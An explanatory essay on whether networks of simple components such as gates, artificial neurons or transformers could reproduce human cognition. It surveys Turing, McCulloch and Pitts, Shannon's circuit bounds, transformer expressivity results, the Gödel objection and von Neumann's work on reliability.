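# Whether scaling up and combining simple computing components could reproduce human cognition

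## The claim and the premises it rests on

Many people who expect machines to match human thinking argue from how the brain is built. No single brain cell thinks, yet brain cells connected in the right way can do algebra and follow a joke. No single switch in a computer thinks either, so perhaps enough switches, connected well, could do the same. "Cognition" here means perceiving, remembering, learning, reasoning, planning and using language, regardless of whether the system feels anything.

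Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, gave the argument in about its shortest form when he accepted an honorary doctorate from the University of Toronto in June 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he called the brain "a biological computer" and asked why a digital one could not do the same things. It is a fair question, though asking "why not?" leaves the doubter to do the proving. *Will AI Succeed?*, the draft of one side of a debate book, defends that division of labour: only a logical or mathematical proof could show that cognition is beyond computation, and no such proof has won general acceptance. (Mathematicians do have accepted proofs of this kind for other tasks, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop.) So nobody has shown the thing to be impossible. Showing that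 somebody could build it takes more, and the argument needs at least these premises:

1. Cognition is the product of brain parts, none of which thinks.
2. Simple computing components can do whatever those parts contribute.
3. People can build enough of these components and run them fast enough.
4. People can find an arrangement of them that yields human abilities.

Therefore a machine could reproduce human cognition.

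Anyone who believes that thinking belongs to an immortal soul will reject premise 1, but nearly everyone who takes cognition to be a physical process accepts it. In *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, Harnad (2003) even defines a machine as any causal physical system. By that definition humans are already machines, and the only remaining question is which kinds of machine can do what.

The usual support for premise 2 is that the same function can run in very different materials. Dawson (2013) points out in *Mind Body World* that hydraulic channels, electronic parts and neural circuits can all serve as an AND gate, a part whose output is on only when both its inputs are on. Whether everything a neuron contributes can also be reproduced in other materials is a further question, and the mathematician Alan Turing raised it as an objection to his own position in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*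 (1950). He wrote that the nervous system is continuous, and that a small difference in the impulse reaching a neuron can make a large difference to the impulse leaving it, whereas a digital computer jumps between separate states. On his view, the digital computer need only give the right sort of answer. If a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities has to give the value of π, a digital computer cannot predict its exact answer, but it can choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with the middle one the most likely. A questioner would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

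Premise 3 is largely a matter of counting, and premise 4 is the most likely to fail. If the first two premises are true, the brain shows that at least one workable arrangement exists. Evolution found that arrangement, but there is no guarantee that engineers will. Sutskever himself does not seem to think that quantity is enough. Late in 2024, The Decoder reports, he indicated that the earlier principles of scaling up (adding components, computation or training data while the basic design stays the same) had reached their limits. The conclusion could also be true even if premise 2 is false. A machine might reach human abilities through an arrangement quite unlike a brain's, and then it would hardly matter if neurons did something that no gate could copy.

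### Two kinds of component

The biological component is the neuron, a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse when their total is large enough. It affects other neurons at junctions called synapses, which vary in strength and can change with use. The simplest computing component is the logic gate, which outputs 0 or 1 according to a fixed rule about its inputs. An artificial neuron loosely imitates a biological one. It multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. It usually exists only as a few lines of arithmetic in a program, which logic gates carry out.

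Engineers stack artificial neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and most of them set the strength of a single connection. Training automatically adjusts the parameters in small steps, example after example, so that the network makes fewer errors. A large language model is a network with very many parameters, trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Computation is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of those operations per second.

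Gates and artificial neurons can do only a few things and, for practical purposes, always do them correctly. Other versions of the argument start from much larger components, whole programs whose skill is narrow or unreliable. The production system, a design that psychologists have used since the 1960s to simulate human problem solving, falls somewhere in between. As Dawson describes it, a set of rules shares a memory, and each rule pairs a condition with an action. When the memory meets a rule's condition, that rule takes control, changes the memory's contents and then gives up control. The change may trigger another rule. The rules never communicate directly. Dawson compares them to nest-building insects, each of which responds to what the last one added to the nest. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a whole mind made of mindless agents. In current usage, an agent is something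 more complex, a language model that acts in repeated steps, often with tools, toward a set task.

Evidence about one kind of component does not carry over to the other, though the two are easy to conflate. If ten error-prone agents do better as a committee than any of them does alone, the result shows that a group can correct errors, but it has no bearing on whether gates can do the work of neurons. Training has also already given each agent a great deal of internal structure, so a team of agents is a poor example of ability arising from parts that lack it.

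### What "reproduce" can mean

The word "reproduce" in the conclusion has at least three meanings, and the premises support them unequally.

Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever means. Dawson observes that infinitely many procedures can compute the same function, so weak equivalence tells us very little about how a system works inside. The best-known test for it is Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The test can be easy to pass when the range of behaviour tested is narrow enough. In the early 1970s, forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated one, and could not tell them apart better than chance. ELIZA, an earlier program that played a psychotherapist,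 convinced some of its users that it was human, though it only looked for keywords and fitted pieces of the user's own sentences into templates. Neither program came near weak equivalence with a person across the full range of human behaviour, which shows that a small sample of behaviour can mislead people about the rest.

Strong equivalence requires the same outputs by the same steps, on the same kind of internal representations. Dawson illustrates this with a table of road distances between thirteen places in Alberta. A reader can see at once that Edmonton is 439 kilometres from Fort McMurray, but finding the compass direction from one to the other takes a statistical procedure that turns all the distances into a map. A machine that stores the table and a machine that stores the map could give identical answers to every question. An outsider could still measure a difference in their speed,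 because the table machine would answer questions about distance quickly and questions about direction slowly, while the map machine would do the opposite.

Psychologists use clues like these to find out how people think. AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people talk aloud while they solved puzzles. In one puzzle, people had to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. One solver spoke 2,186 words in twenty minutes. To test whether a program worked through the puzzle as the solver did, and didn't just produce the right digits, Newell and Simon turned the solver's words into a chart of 238 states of knowledge, including dead ends, and checked how closely the program's own chart matched it.

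The third meaning is having a mind, which involves understanding and perhaps feeling. Matching human behaviour cannot show whether a machine has one, and Harnad doubts that anything could. He thinks a robot whose abilities were indistinguishable from ours would probably feel, but that we could never be sure.

Premise 4 covers only human abilities, so the argument supports only weak equivalence. Strong equivalence would also require the arrangement people find to follow the same steps as the brain. Concluding that the arrangement has a mind requires a fifth premise, that performing the right computation is enough to have a mind, and many people who accept the other four premises reject this one.

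### Parts and wholes

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it, and the fallacy of division is the reverse, inferring that the parts have a property merely because the whole does. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a team of investigators. Every member may be excellent and the team still poor because they cannot work together, and an excellent team may include people who are not researchers but keep the office running.

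A familiar objection to thinking machines is that no computer can understand anything because no transistor does. This argument commits the fallacy of composition. By the same reasoning, nothing would be visible, since every visible object consists of atoms and, as The Fallacy Files points out, atoms are too small to see.

Some inferences from parts to wholes are good. According to *The fallacies of composition and division*, by van Eemeren and Grootendorst, a property transfers between parts and whole only if it is absolute, meaning that one can check for it without comparing the thing to a standard, and does not depend on how the parts fit together. "Wooden" meets both conditions, so a chair with only wooden parts is a wooden chair. "Light" fails because it is relative, and an agricultural machine built entirely of light parts can still be heavy. "Poisonous" fails because it depends on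 structure. Sodium and chlorine are both deadly, but table salt, which is made of them, is edible. Anyone who accepts premise 1 must also count thinking as a property that depends on structure, because the brain thinks and no neuron does. The fact that no part of a computer thinks is therefore not evidence about whether the computer does.

Enthusiasts can also go wrong by inferring that, because the brain is an enormous collection of simple parts and it thinks, any such collection will think. A liver is also a very large collection of cells, and it does not think. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst draw a triangle and a rectangle, each built from four triangles of the same kind, so the two figures differ only in how their parts are arranged.

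A portrait woven on a loom is a larger example of the same thing. In 1840 Charles Babbage, who designed an early mechanical computer, displayed a woven picture of the loom inventor Joseph Marie Jacquard that most guests took for an engraving. LibreTexts' *Componentiality, Computability, and Cognition* explains that 24,000 punched cards controlled the loom, that each card only raised certain threads for one row, and that no card contained the portrait. If the cards were shuffled, the loom would do just as much work, but the cloth would show no recognizable portrait.

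### Turing's case in 1950

In the paper best known for the imitation game, Turing also thought that many of the supposed limitations of machines were associated with the very small storage capacity of the machines people had met. He was responding to claims that a machine could never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he guessed that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen. Nearly all of these were ugly, served one narrow purpose and were useless for a slightly different one, so people concluded that machines had to be like that. He compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

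Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of states it can be in, which is the number of binary digits (bits) needed to tell those states apart. A wheel that clicks round through three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000, so it could be in roughly 2^165,000 states. What such a machine does next depends on its present state and its input, so a machine with three states has at most three ways of responding to the same question. Turing therefore remarked that to say machines cannot behave in very varied ways is just to say that they have little storage. He added that, until shortly before he wrote, machines that could hold even a thousand digits had been very rare.

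This argument works well against the bad induction, because the machines of 1950 were a poor sample from which to judge what machines could ever do. It works less well as a positive argument, because storage makes varied behaviour possible but doesn't produce it. A machine with a billion digits of memory could still print only zeros. Turing also didn't use the argument for every item on the list. He answered the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes by saying that a machine could deliberately make arithmetic errors to fool the questioner. He thought it possible to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but idiotic to try.

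Turing estimated how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game. In a 1947 lecture, which KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* recounts, he put the memory of the human brain at about 10^10 bits and that of the computer he was designing at 200,000, "probably comparable with the memory capacity of a minnow". In his 1950 paper he cited estimates for the brain from 10^10 to 10^15 bits and favoured the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction served the higher types of thinking and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the game took more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". That is 125 megabytes, or half his figure for the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with this much storage would play so well that an average questioner would have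 no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The paper does not derive these figures, and the estimates it cites for the brain differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

Turing was not very worried about engineering, since 10^7 bits of storage was already practicable and the machine parts that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. In the terms used above, he considered premise 3 nearly safe and premise 4 the difficulty, because he thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write roughly 10^9 digits, provided "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method, and suggested programming a child's mind and educating it.

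Turing supported his general view with two analogies, one of them from nuclear physics. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above a certain size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds, he suggested, are below the critical size, so an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are above it and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. The comparison is attractive because size alone produces a change of kind in the pile. This happens because a smaller share of the neutrons in a bigger pile escapes through the surface before setting off others. Turing named nothing in a mind or a computer that would play the same part.

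The other analogy compares the mind to an onion. Some mental operations can be explained in purely mechanical terms, so we say that they are not the real mind and strip them off like a skin. We find another skin underneath and strip that off too. If we keep going, we eventually reach either the real mind or a last skin with nothing in it, in which case the whole mind was mechanical. The analogy does not settle which will happen.

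Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and that if he had, he would not have taken such pains over the fallacies in opposing views. He called his analogies of the atomic pile and the onion "recitations tending to produce belief". He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

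## What networks of simple parts can compute

Premise 2 is that simple computing components can do whatever brain parts contribute to cognition. Identifying those contributions is a task for biology. Mathematicians have proved a good deal since the 1940s about what simple components can do, which is partly a mathematical question.

### Threshold units and loops

A neurophysiologist and a young logician, McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, replaced the neuron with a unit that either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. They made five assumptions:

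1. Firing is all or nothing.
2. A fixed number of synapses must be active at nearly the same time to make a unit fire.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the unit from firing.
5. The wiring never changes.

Real neurons are more complicated than these units, but the simplification makes a unit's firing equivalent to a logical statement about what happened one tick earlier. A unit with two incoming connections and a threshold of two fires only if both neighbours fired (AND). If the threshold is one, either neighbour is enough (OR). If the second connection is inhibitory, the unit can represent "the first but not the second".

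McCulloch and Pitts proved that, for any net without loops, one can write each unit's behaviour as a logical formula about the net's inputs at fixed earlier moments. They also proved that one can build a net without loops that obeys any such formula, as long as the formula is false when all the inputs are silent. This condition is necessary because a unit with no input cannot fire.

"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes a net that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. The net's "cold" unit fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two time steps. Its "heat" unit fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. Four or five such units are enough to reproduce the illusion,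 at least on paper.

An input to a net without loops passes through in a fixed number of ticks and leaves no trace. But if a unit's output feeds back to its own input, one pulse can keep it firing indefinitely, so the net's behaviour can depend on something that happened arbitrarily long ago. McCulloch and Pitts used such loops to imitate learning, showing that a net whose connections change with experience has an equivalent net with fixed connections and loops. They warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", since they thought that learning alters the nervous system. They were claiming only weak equivalence, in the sense used earlier.

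Several of McCulloch and Pitts's theorems show that some changes to the unit make no difference to what nets can compute. For instance, inhibition could block a unit outright or only raise its threshold. Any behaviour possible under one rule is possible under the other, perhaps with more units and a longer delay. This is encouraging for premise 2, though the proofs cover only the variations the two men considered.

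McCulloch and Pitts added, without proof, that a net with a tape and the means to read and write on it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. A Turing machine, which Turing described in the 1930s, is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape. A net with loops but no tape can compute only some of what a Turing machine can. A net of 100 units, for example, has at most 2^100 states, so it cannot keep count of a long enough series of events.

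### One kind of gate is enough

Engineers can get the same power from a single kind of logic gate. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. XOR ("exclusive or") is a different function, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Four NAND gates are enough to build it:

| a | b | c = NAND(a, b) | d = NAND(a, c) | e = NAND(b, c) | NAND(d, e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
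| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. No gate in the circuit computes XOR, and the same four gates wired differently would compute something else.

NAND gates can build every Boolean function, meaning every rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination of n binary inputs. Feeding the same signal into both inputs of a NAND gate gives NOT, a NAND followed by a NOT gives AND, and a NAND with a NOT on each input gives OR. A circuit for any function can then be built from the function's full table. Each row that should give 1 gets an AND that outputs 1 only for that combination of inputs, using NOT wherever the row has a 0, and these ANDs are joined with OR. NAND gates are therefore universal for Boolean functions, meaning that some arrangement of them computes each function in the class.

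Memory again comes from a loop. Two NAND gates can store one bit if each receives the other's output as one of its inputs. While the two remaining inputs stay at 1, the pair holds whichever of two states it is in. A brief 0 on one of those inputs puts the pair into one state, and a brief 0 on the other puts it into the opposite state.

Engineers can build a general-purpose computer from gates and memory. Turing divided it into a store that holds both data and instructions, an executive unit that carries out single operations, and a control that ensures the instructions are followed in the right order. Conditional instructions, such as "if position 4505 contains 0, go next to the instruction in position 6707", let a short program repeat a step until some condition holds. Turing pointed out that one such computer can imitate any machine that moves between separate states, given a description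 of that machine, enough storage and enough speed, so nobody needs to design new hardware for each new task.

So if a finite program can describe closely enough what a neuron does, gates can reproduce it. The biological half of premise 2 is that such a program exists, and no theorem about gates can settle that.

### The price

The table method for building circuits can require a very large circuit, because a function of n inputs has a table with 2^n rows. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 that for most functions no method can do much better. He proved this by counting the possible functions and circuits, without examining any particular function.

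Each of the 2^n rows of a truth table can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions of n inputs. To specify a circuit of s gates, one chooses each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs. In the University of Washington's *Lecture 3*, this gives at most 3s² + n choices per gate and fewer than 2^(3s log s) circuits altogether. If s is 2^n/3n, there are fewer than 2^(2^n) circuits, so some functions have no circuit of that size. Slightly smaller circuits, with 2^n/4n gates, can compute at most one function in every 2^(2^(n−2)).

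The number of gates that is enough to compute any function of n inputs is known almost exactly. Lecture notes by Sabharwal (2004) give Shannon's result that most functions need about 2^n/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov's 1965 result that about 2^n/n gates are enough for every function.

A single yes-or-no question about a ten-by-ten black-and-white picture has 100 inputs, one for each dot. For 100 inputs, 2^100/100 is about 1.3 × 10^28 gates. A factory that made a billion gates a second would need about 400 billion years to produce them, roughly thirty times the age of the universe.

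Cognition may need far fewer parts than this. Most functions are tables of 0s and 1s with no pattern, and nobody has a use for them. Functions with some structure can need far fewer gates. The parity function, for instance, outputs 1 when the number of 1s among its inputs is odd. For 100 inputs, a chain of 99 XORs computes it, which takes 396 NAND gates. If premise 1 is true, whatever the brain computes must also need relatively few parts, since the brain computes it with a network that fits in a skull.

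The counting argument does show how little universality guarantees. Some arrangement exists, but it may be far too large to build or impossible to find. *Boolean Circuits*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, points out that circuits exist even for problems that no program can solve. One such problem is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. For programs of any one fixed length, the right answers form a finite table, so a circuit that gives them exists. But no general procedure can produce these circuits for every length, because that procedure would solve the problem.

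Shannon wrote in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) that working out what a given circuit does is comparatively simple, while finding a circuit that does a given job is generally harder, especially if one wants the best circuit. Training a network is one way to search for a suitable arrangement of parts, and it too is intractable in the worst case.

### Approximating any smooth curve

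Artificial neurons work with decimal numbers, so continuous functions are a better measure of what they can compute than Boolean functions. George Cybenko proved the corresponding result, the universal approximation theorem, in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a broader form the same year. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single layer of artificial neurons between its inputs and its output matches the function to within that margin everywhere in the range.

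A network with one input can match any continuous curve as closely as desired by placing many narrow blocks side by side, like the thin bars of a bar chart. Each block is made from two artificial neurons with S-shaped responses. When such a neuron has a very large weight, its response is almost a step, low on one side of a chosen point and high on the other. Subtracting one step from another that starts slightly earlier leaves a narrow block, whose height can be set to fit the curve.

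The universal approximation theorem puts no practical limit on the number of neurons needed, and it provides no method for finding the weights. A network that divides each input's range into ten intervals and uses a separate block of neurons for every combination would need 10^100 blocks for 100 inputs. More efficient constructions need far fewer neurons for well-behaved functions, but that saving depends on properties of the function that the theorem alone doesn't guarantee. Universal approximation is a reason to think that suitable weights exist, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect neural networks to learn anything.

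### Parity, and why depth helps

The best-known negative result about neural networks concerns parity. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed a network with one adjustable stage. The network has a set of detectors, each of which takes some of the inputs and outputs 0 or 1. A single output unit adds these values using adjustable weights and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold.

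Suppose first that there are two inputs and each detector sees only one. To compute XOR, the unit must fire when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, which makes the unit fire when both inputs are 1. XOR requires it not to fire in that case, so no choice of weights works.

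Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity on n inputs requires at least one detector that looks at all n of them. Suppose that no detector looks at more than k inputs. Parity depends only on how many inputs are 1, so the weighted sum still gives the right answers after it is averaged over every reordering of the inputs. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of 1s. It must be at or below the threshold for zero 1s, above it for one, at or below it for two, and so on up to n, so it crosses the threshold at least n times. A polynomial of degree at most k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least n.

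This theorem covers only networks with one adjustable stage and detectors of limited view, though it is often said to prove that neural networks cannot compute XOR. Adding a second stage removes the difficulty. For 100 inputs, one threshold unit can fire when at least one input is on, another when at least two are on, and so on up to 100. An output unit that alternately adds and subtracts their signals then gives the parity, with 101 units in all. Minsky and Papert lacked a good way to train such networks.

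Parity also shows how much extra layers can reduce the number of gates a circuit needs. A circuit with one layer of ANDs feeding a single OR needs a separate AND for every combination with an odd number of 1s. For 100 inputs that is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. A tree of XORs, in which the first level combines pairs of inputs and each later level combines pairs of results, needs only the 396 NAND gates mentioned above, in 21 layers. The tree is smaller because each level reuses results from the level below. In the 1980s Johan Håstad proved that with AND, OR and NOT gates and any fixed number of layers, the number of gates needed for parity grows exponentially with a power of the number of inputs.

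The kind of part matters as well as the depth. Two layers of threshold units can compute parity, but a network of AND and OR gates with any fixed number of layers needs impractically many gates to compute it for large inputs.

### What a language model can compute in one pass

Both points apply to today's large language models, nearly all of which use a network design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a step called attention gives each token's position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes the result. After the last layer, the model produces one new token.

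The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text, so a longer text makes this computation wider but not deeper (He, Fan and colleagues, *Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). A single pass is therefore a shallow circuit, a kind of circuit theorists know a lot about.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with two classes of circuit. In both classes, the depth does not grow with the input, a gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. AC⁰ allows AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. If a transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, one pass can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can. If the number of digits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length,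 the limit rises to TC⁰, because averaging many numbers requires something like a majority gate.

AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, so a transformer of the first kind cannot compute it in one pass for texts of every length. TC⁰ circuits can compute parity, but they probably cannot follow a long series of changes. For example, they seem unable to work out where each of five cups ends up after many shuffles, even though going through the shuffles in order takes very little memory. They also seem unable to decide whether a path connects two points in a large network.

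The stronger claims about what transformers cannot do are tentative because they depend on unproven beliefs about complexity classes. For example, complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved it is smaller at all.

The limits also concern texts of unbounded length, and a moderate number of layers may be enough for texts of realistic length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to follow any fixed finite-state process (one with a fixed number of possible states, like the cups) through n symbols. Much as in the XOR tree, the network combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. By this formula, 64 symbols take 29 layers and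 about 262,000 symbols take 77. Smaller open models of 2024 had 32 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had 80.

To check whether training finds such solutions, they also trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects and measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. In the best runs, doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Doubling the network's width added only about seven shuffles. At least on this task, adding components as extra layers helped far more than adding them as extra width.

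### Writing out the steps

A language model can spread its work over several passes by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving its answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text connects the passes in a loop and serves as a memory. McCulloch and Pitts had described the same remedy, which was to add a tape to a net.

How much chain of thought helps depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out most of the results below in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and their 2025 paper tightened the result in the second row.

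| Steps written for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still at most TC⁰ |
| About n | Every finite-state process, and at most what a Turing machine can do in roughly n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

The proof of what transformers can do has the model imitate a Turing machine. The model writes one token for each step of the machine, recording its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The model does not store the tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that to find the symbol at the machine's current position, the model adds up all the moves so far to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote then.

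*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that, for any reasonable budget of at least n reasoning steps, raising the budget to a slightly higher power, say from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. So however long the reasoning is, there is some problem that longer reasoning would make solvable.

These theorems concern idealised models. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed, among other things, that a transformer can spread its attention perfectly evenly over the best-matching positions and ignore the rest, and that it uses more digits as the text grows. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, studied a model closer to real ones, with the usual smooth form of attention and rounded numbers. It can still imitate Turing machines, but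 its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Ordinary 16-bit numbers are enough for this construction up to about 10^38 tokens.

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small models to solve Sudokus by systematic search. Models that periodically replaced their notes with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept adding to one chain of notes failed once it became too long. Larger models could handle longer chains, as the new theory suggested, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. They add that even when a transformer can express a solution, training will not necessarily find it.

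There is some evidence that written steps help models compute answers in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts early experiments in which a model's score on evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent when it wrote out its working. In the paper's own experiments, small transformers trained to follow sequences of shuffles and similar operations with a written chain gave correct answers at every length. When the chain was erased just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, as the paper's theorems predict.

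They then tried this on open language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Putting the sentences of the chain in random order did not lower accuracy, but scrambling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. The mathematics result is weaker evidence about limits than the one on shuffles, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on these problems. It shows that these models rely on their chains, but other models might not need them.

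For premise 2, this means that a fixed stack of layers is a poor substitute for a brain on tasks that require many dependent steps. Adding a loop removes this limitation but takes more time, because a model that writes a million steps has to run a million passes.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

All of this concerns how much computation a task needs. A different objection is that human mathematicians can do something that no computation can do, however large. If it is right, premise 2 is false. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the argument famous in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In outline it runs like this:

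1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is the work of a machine. Then some formal system F, a fixed set of axioms and rules, proves exactly the arithmetical statements that she could ever establish.
2. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that, if F is consistent (never proves a contradiction) and includes enough arithmetic, one can construct a statement G that F cannot prove. G amounts to "F does not prove this statement", so if F is consistent, G is true.
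3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step. Since F could have been any system, no machine can account for her reasoning.

Penrose went on to conclude that the brain must make use of physical processes that no computer can simulate.

Turing had already answered a version of this in 1950, which he called the mathematical objection. His own theorem implies that, for any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. A typical one describes a machine closely related to the computer and asks whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. Turing replied that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He admitted that we feel superior when a machine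 answers such a question wrongly, but pointed out that we often answer questions wrongly ourselves. He added that we can feel superior only to the particular machine that made the mistake, and that even if some people are cleverer than that machine, other machines might be cleverer than those people.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more damaging objection to the third step in 1960. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. She may have good grounds for confidence in a short list of textbook axioms. But the F in this argument contains everything she could ever come to accept, and writing it down might take an enormously long program. The argument doesn't explain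 how she could be sure that this program contains no contradiction. Very good logicians have been wrong about much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction.

Lucas answered that people make mistakes but differ from an inconsistent formal system, which proves every statement, because they withdraw something when they notice a contradiction. People do this, but a program can too. Gödel's theorem limits consistent systems, so it does not apply to a machine that reasons well but sometimes makes mistakes and corrects the ones it finds. Penrose tried to avoid the problem of mistakes by considering only what mathematicians regard as established beyond doubt. His argument still requires that they know everything in this category is consistent, and the objection is that they may not know this.

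In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that the mind can never solve. He hoped for the first but did not claim to have ruled out the second.

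## How weak and unreliable parts combine into a stronger whole

The theorems about gates and artificial neurons assume that the parts never fail. Real neurons misfire, and language models often give wrong answers. Either can serve as a component only if some way of combining them is more reliable than a single one.

Combining many unreliable parts into a stronger whole requires a rule of combination, which turns the parts' outputs into a single output, ideally a better one than any part gives alone. Averaging is one such rule. The average of a thousand cheap thermometers' readings is usually much more accurate than a typical reading, because some thermometers read too high and others too low. But if the factory set all of them two degrees too high, the average will be two degrees too high as well.

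### Von Neumann's faulty gates

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from gates that each give the wrong output with some small probability ε. He assumed that failures are independent of one another.

A machine built from unreliable parts soon produces noise unless something corrects their errors. The simplest memory is a unit that keeps itself firing by feeding its output back to its input. If the unit errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that it still holds the right bit after s steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. When ε is 0.5 per cent, this chance falls to 68 per cent after 100 steps and, after 500, is barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

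Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of a network and take a majority vote on their outputs. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so an error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent. But the gate that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails 1 per cent of the time, the final error rate is 3.7 per cent. Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below that gate's own failure rate, because the output always comes from some last gate.

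In a long computation, each round of voting receives the errors left over from the round before. If ε is below one in six, the error can settle at a level slightly above ε. If ε is one in six or more, the error gradually rises to 50 per cent, however good the inputs were. This limit applies when the three inputs to every gate should agree, which is rarely true in a useful network. Von Neumann's full proof needed extra voting gates and an ε below 0.73 per cent. His method was also impractical, because each additional step in the longest chain of gates triples the size of the machine. For a chain of 160 steps, the machine grows by a factor of 2 × 10^76, slightly more than the number of electrons then thought to exist in the universe.

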